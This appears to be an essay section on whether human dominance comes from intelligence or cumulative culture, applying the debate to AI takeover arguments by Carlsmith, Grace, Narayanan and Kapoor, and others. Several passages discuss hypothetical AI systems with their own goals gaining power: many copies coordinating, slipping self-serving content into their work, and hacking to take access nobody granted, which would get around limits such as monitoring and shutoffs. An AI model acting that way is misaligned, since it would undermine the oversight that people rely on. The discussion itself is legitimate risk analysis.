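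Their evidence comes partly from brain imaging. The same small area of the left parietal lobe is active when people use tools and when they watch others use them, so copying a technique seems to involve working out how it functions. They also cite experiments where chains of ten people made paper aeroplanes or wire towers. The learners' technical reasoning best predicted improvement along the chain, whether they learned by watching or by talking.

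These findings count against the idea that copying is mindless, but they don't show how far the same people would have got without anyone to copy. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, compared groups with isolated individuals on a computer task in which participants built virtual objects. Reasoning was important for innovation, but groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time, and large, partially connected groups did best. Derex and his colleagues don't deny that individual intelligence matters, and Osiurak and Reynaud don't deny that social learning speeds up progress. They disagree about which contributes more.

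Recent work on animals makes it harder to say what is special about humans. Alice Bridges and colleagues reported in 2024 that bumblebees could learn from trained bees to open a two-step puzzle box that no bee had opened alone. That year, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported a similar result for chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. None of the 66 animals solved a food puzzle in three months, but after the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned to solve it.

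So some animals besides humans can learn from others what they fail to invent, though in both cases people had to supply the solution. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman (2024) suggest that human culture is unusual because it is open-ended, with no obvious limit to what people can add. Osiurak and Reynaud would attribute this to reasoning, because it takes an analogy to see that a technique for cracking nuts could also break stone.

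### Which abilities count as cognitive

How much this counts against Carlsmith depends on what "cognitive abilities" covers. His list includes learning, communicating and cooperating, the abilities Henrich's explanation relies on. Ten million chimpanzees living close together wouldn't build a city, so something about human minds must make cumulative culture possible, and Carlsmith claims little more than that in the backdrop. Henrich and Muthukrishna deny that human brilliance comes from "innate brainpower or raw computational capacities". If they're right, individual inventive brilliance doesn't explain human dominance, but Carlsmith doesn't claim that it does.

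Henrich's equation implies that better learning ability can make up for a much smaller population, because α and β depend partly on how well people learn. If learners of the difficult skill lost only half as much in copying, with the same spread, the skill would survive in a population of about 19 instead of 616.

But N describes the group, not any single learner. And since human brains were much the same long before anyone built a missile, individual ability alone doesn't explain why human power grew so much. Someone who favours the cognitive explanation can reply that the same abilities had longer to work, just as a constant interest rate produces a growing balance. That would be a good reply if knowledge always accumulated at a steady rate, but if Henrich is right about isolated groups, accumulation can also stop or reverse, depending on how many people are in contact.

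It therefore remains disputed whether population size, institutions and inherited knowledge explain some of human power that individual abilities do not. Carlsmith acknowledges this in another footnote, writing that the most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology. He also says his backdrop might mislead about the role of intelligence relative to technology, culture and economic interaction.

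Henrich and Muthukrishna discuss some of the more direct evidence, which comes from American patents between 1880 and 1940. Winkler and colleagues found that people with the same surname produced more patents when they lived in counties with a greater variety of surnames, a rough sign of varied backgrounds and skills. Inventive people may have moved to such places, so the researchers also looked at differences in immigration that depended on accidents such as famines abroad and railway routes. If the surroundings caused the difference, a person's inventiveness depends partly on who else lives nearby, which a test of that person's abilities wouldn't measure.

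## What the cultural explanation implies for AI

If people owe much of their power to inherited knowledge and to one another, an AI system could be cleverer than any person and still be weak. Katja Grace (2022) argues for this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* by imagining Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Other people's intelligence produced most of what Bob enjoys. He also has banks, instant messaging and the internet to help him deal with strangers, whereas Alice has at most an occasional meeting of several tribes.

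Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, concludes that a machine only as clever as a person would do little better than Alice if it had nothing else to draw on. She also doubts that intelligence is a huge advantage among people who share the same cultural inheritance. In the figures she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. An agent twice as clever as anyone else might earn enough to buy more of society's technology, but that technology wouldn't be twice as good.

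She thinks that people who expect one somewhat superhuman system to overpower humanity often confuse what a person can do with what a society can do. Even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs. She says that anyone who expects a system slightly smarter than a person to make even better weapons is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

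What people can do with society's knowledge also depends on their affordances, meaning the rights, roles, resources and access that society grants them. A president can do more than a prisoner who has read the same books. Grace points out that people may choose to grant AI systems few affordances. The systems might own nothing and hold no office, and the money they earn might go to the companies that run them. A system that wrote advertisements all day would then gain no power from its work, unless it slipped in something that served its own goals. People would also have a good reason to keep important jobs from a system if they couldn't tell what its goals were.

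AI systems can read much of what people have written down, and Grace's best guess is that they will be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. If so, they would be in "an even better position to compete with humans" under the cultural explanation than under the explanation from individual intelligence. She expects that they could also acquire unwritten knowledge, such as habits that people pick up from colleagues or the know-how built into a factory, if people gave them the same opportunities. That leaves affordances as the main obstacle to AI systems becoming powerful.

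### One system or a hundred thousand

Grace's factor of a hundred thousand applies to a single system. Suppose a project takes 100,000 people three years and the work divides perfectly.

| Workforce | Time to finish |
| --- | --- |
| 100,000 people | 3 years |
| 100,000 people and one system worth two people | 3 years minus about half an hour |
| One system worth two people | 150,000 years |
| 100,000 copies of a system worth one person | 3 years |
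| 100,000 people and 100,000 copies | 18 months |

The copies don't need to be cleverer than anyone. There could also be fewer of them, because a person works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. About 24,000 copies working nonstop at human speed would put in the same hours.

These figures assume that a project requires only thinking. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, which is physical work that software can't do. If half of the three years is spent on steps that extra minds can't speed up, doubling the workforce saves nine months instead of eighteen, and the project would take at least a year and a half however many copies worked on it. The copies would also need computers and electricity, and whoever provided these could cut them off.

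The copies would also have to coordinate, and on some tasks adding copies can make results worse. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared single AI agents with several kinds of team, using the same tools and amount of computing for each. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, teams with a central coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the previous one, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

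Work in formal mathematics seems easy to divide among many agents. In August 2026, a team of agents running on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, began writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They finished in eleven days. Anthropic reports that the agents worked in parallel, stating intermediate results, checking one another's statements and proving them. People sometimes commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. But the agents had a great deal to build on, since Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s.

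Grace accepts that many AI systems together could be more capable than a large number of people. She thinks their ability to take over probably depends on their total cognitive labour. A total slightly above von Neumann's would not be enough, while the equivalent of a million human civilisations probably would. Her objection is therefore much stronger against a single AI system than against many, and Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a single system to take over.

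### A collective brain made of copies

Carlsmith had already replied briefly in the footnote where he concedes that the most powerful human actors have been groups with technology. He writes that non-human agents can form groups too, and that the ability to create and use technology better than people do is a large part of what would make them formidable. He compares them with corporations. A corporation can do much more than any one employee, especially when its work can be divided, but its employees' abilities limit it and their values guide it. Human abilities and values would not limit and guide a corporation made up entirely of AI systems in the same way.

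The comparison also helps answer another of Grace's objections, that the usual argument for AI risk would equally prove that corporations will take over the world. But Carlsmith says little about why groups of AI systems would work well together, and he acknowledges that the backdrop needs more detail here.

Some of that detail comes from Dwarkesh Patel, in his podcast interview *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025). Patel argued that if progress depends on how many minds a population has and how well they are connected, future AI systems that could do anything a person can do on a computer would have enormous advantages. A developer can copy a trained system along with everything it has learned, instead of spending decades teaching each one, as people do with children. There could be billions of copies, and they could exchange their internal states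 instead of talking. He suggested that people would be like the isolated Tasmanians compared with such a population.

Henrich agreed that AI had "great potential for expanding the collective brain", but he had several worries. Many innovations began as copying mistakes, and others came from chance meetings. He mentioned a phone-tracking study in Silicon Valley, which found that companies cite each other's patents more often when their employees visit the same coffee shops. Wars, pandemics and bad weather also force people to deal with new problems, and a population that is too uniform might not get enough of these shocks. He also wasn't sure an AI would have thought of some of the institutions that changed how people cooperate, such as the small nuclear family, which he credits to one branch of Christianity.

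Henrich's worry about mistakes fits his model of how skills spread. If everyone copied the best net-maker perfectly, the group would keep the skill but never make a better net. An engineer can avoid this trade-off with software by keeping the original, changing a thousand copies in different ways and throwing away the ones that do worse.

Patel similarly proposed copying an excellent team many times and testing it against teams with different cultures. Henrich replied that a team that works well today may not work in ten years, when everything around it has changed. He then conceded that keeping many different versions could solve this.

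AI systems that can consult everyone at once may depend less on chance meetings. Diversity is harder to provide, because a thousand copies of one model share the same blind spots, and random changes won't necessarily reveal what they have all missed. Still, Henrich's worries are mostly about how quickly AI systems would discover new things. A population of AIs that already had most of human knowledge could be powerful without being very inventive.

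### A leap that happens only once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), Magnus Vinding argues that AI could never be to people what people are to chimpanzees. In his view, people made two leaps from zero to one: they acquired symbolic language, which lets them represent and develop complex ideas, and they began to build new technology on old technology. An AI system might predict the movements of the planets slightly better than people can, but it can't repeat the step from no physics to physics. Because people already know a lot about physics, economics and game theory, Vinding also expects them to understand a good deal about any future intelligence, while chimpanzees have no comparable understanding of human politics.

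Vinding is probably right that people could understand the general principles, but understanding them often isn't enough to predict an opponent's next move. For example, someone can know the rules of chess and still lose every game to a computer.

Vinding uses chess to argue that the range of human ability is wide. A beginner has a rating of about 300, Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882, and the best possible machine would have an estimated rating of around 3,600. The best human player is therefore much closer to the best possible machine than to a beginner. But a gap that is small compared with the whole range of ability can still decide a contest. A player who is 700 points behind can expect to score less than 2% of the points in a match.

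Henrich described a more relevant case in the interview with Patel. The Inuit expanded from northern Alaska across the Arctic to Greenland and, by his account, wiped out the Dorset people who already lived there. Both peoples had language and cumulative technology. But the Inuit had bows, dog sleds, whaling boats and customs that kept distant groups in touch. Dorset groups had lost contact with one another and were losing technology.

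Archaeologists still debate why the Dorset disappeared, but if Henrich is right, another people displaced them without any new leap from zero and without better brains. The cultural explanation is therefore less reassuring than it first appears, because AI systems that shared knowledge and cooperated much better than people do might displace people even if no single system were more intelligent than a person.

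Vinding's argument works better against the idea that a small improvement to one machine could suddenly make it dominant. It took a great many people thousands of years to get from the first languages to modern science. He adds that this is no reason to be complacent about AI.

### People who use AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute human power to technology, whereas Russell attributes it to intelligence. By "power" they mean the ability to modify one's environment. Since human brains have changed so little, they explain modern people's much greater power by better knowledge and tools. They see AI as another of those tools, so they think an AI system should be compared with people who use AI, and they don't think AI is more intelligent than those people in any useful sense.

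The comparison matters only if the person contributes something. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess, a person with a computer can hardly do better than play whatever the computer recommends. But they think few real-world tasks are like chess, where very fast calculation is a huge advantage. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes chess from writing, which he thinks has intrinsic limits, and from medical research, where the obstacle is missing knowledge.

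The two also make the falsifiable prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, objected that evolution had no particular reason to make people as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that biology doesn't fix how well people can forecast. Better data, training and AI tools can improve human forecasts, so progress in AI often improves human forecasting as well as AI forecasting.

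This reply is convincing if the AI that people use reliably acts in their interest. But if the AI does most of the work and has goals of its own, it is a mistake to count its abilities as part of human power, because improving those abilities doesn't make people safer.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose to address this problem by limiting what AI systems can do, whatever goals the systems have. They recommend audits, monitoring, automatic shutoffs and giving each system only the access it needs for its task. They argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Their proposal turns Grace's observation about affordances into a policy. It will work only if people keep enforcing the limits and AI systems can't get around them.

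### Ability and power in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were far more capable than when Grace was writing. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four separate machine checks found no errors.

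Grace's arithmetic doesn't apply to this kind of problem, as she recognised in a footnote. If even the best mathematicians can't solve a problem, adding thousands of weaker ones won't help. So the first machine to solve it could be ahead of all human society even if it were only slightly better than the best person.

Claude didn't produce the proof alone, though. Alpöge writes that he had Claude combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and that he found the right place to apply them before Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis a few months earlier, although it found a related result. The proof also depended heavily on earlier mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a number theorist who said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last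 50 years. Without that earlier work, Claude would have been in Alice's position.

Rubinstein notes that five days after the proof's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. This is very fast cumulative culture, with people and an AI system both helping to improve on earlier work.

Claude gained no money, office or legal rights from proving the Riemann Hypothesis. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky worries about a less direct route to power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including developing better AI. That could quickly increase AI's abilities. It is less clear how well the methods would work in politics or business, where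 nobody can check a plan the way the program Lean checks a proof.

Hacking could turn ability into power more directly, because a hacker gains access that nobody granted. An AI system that was good enough at hacking might take some affordances for itself, which makes withholding them a less secure way to limit AI's power.

People have been slower to use AI at work than its abilities might suggest. Narayanan gives figures showing that about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at less than one percentage point. These figures predate the models of late 2026, so they show only how slowly adoption began.

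Radiology is an older example of the same gap. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points to projections that the profession will grow for decades and doubts that this is because radiologists are better than AI at any particular task.

These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations can hold back AI's effects even when its abilities improve quickly. They are weaker evidence that people will keep control of AI. Companies may give AI systems much more access once their competitors profit from doing so. Surveys of AI use also can't measure what a system might do with access it took without permission.
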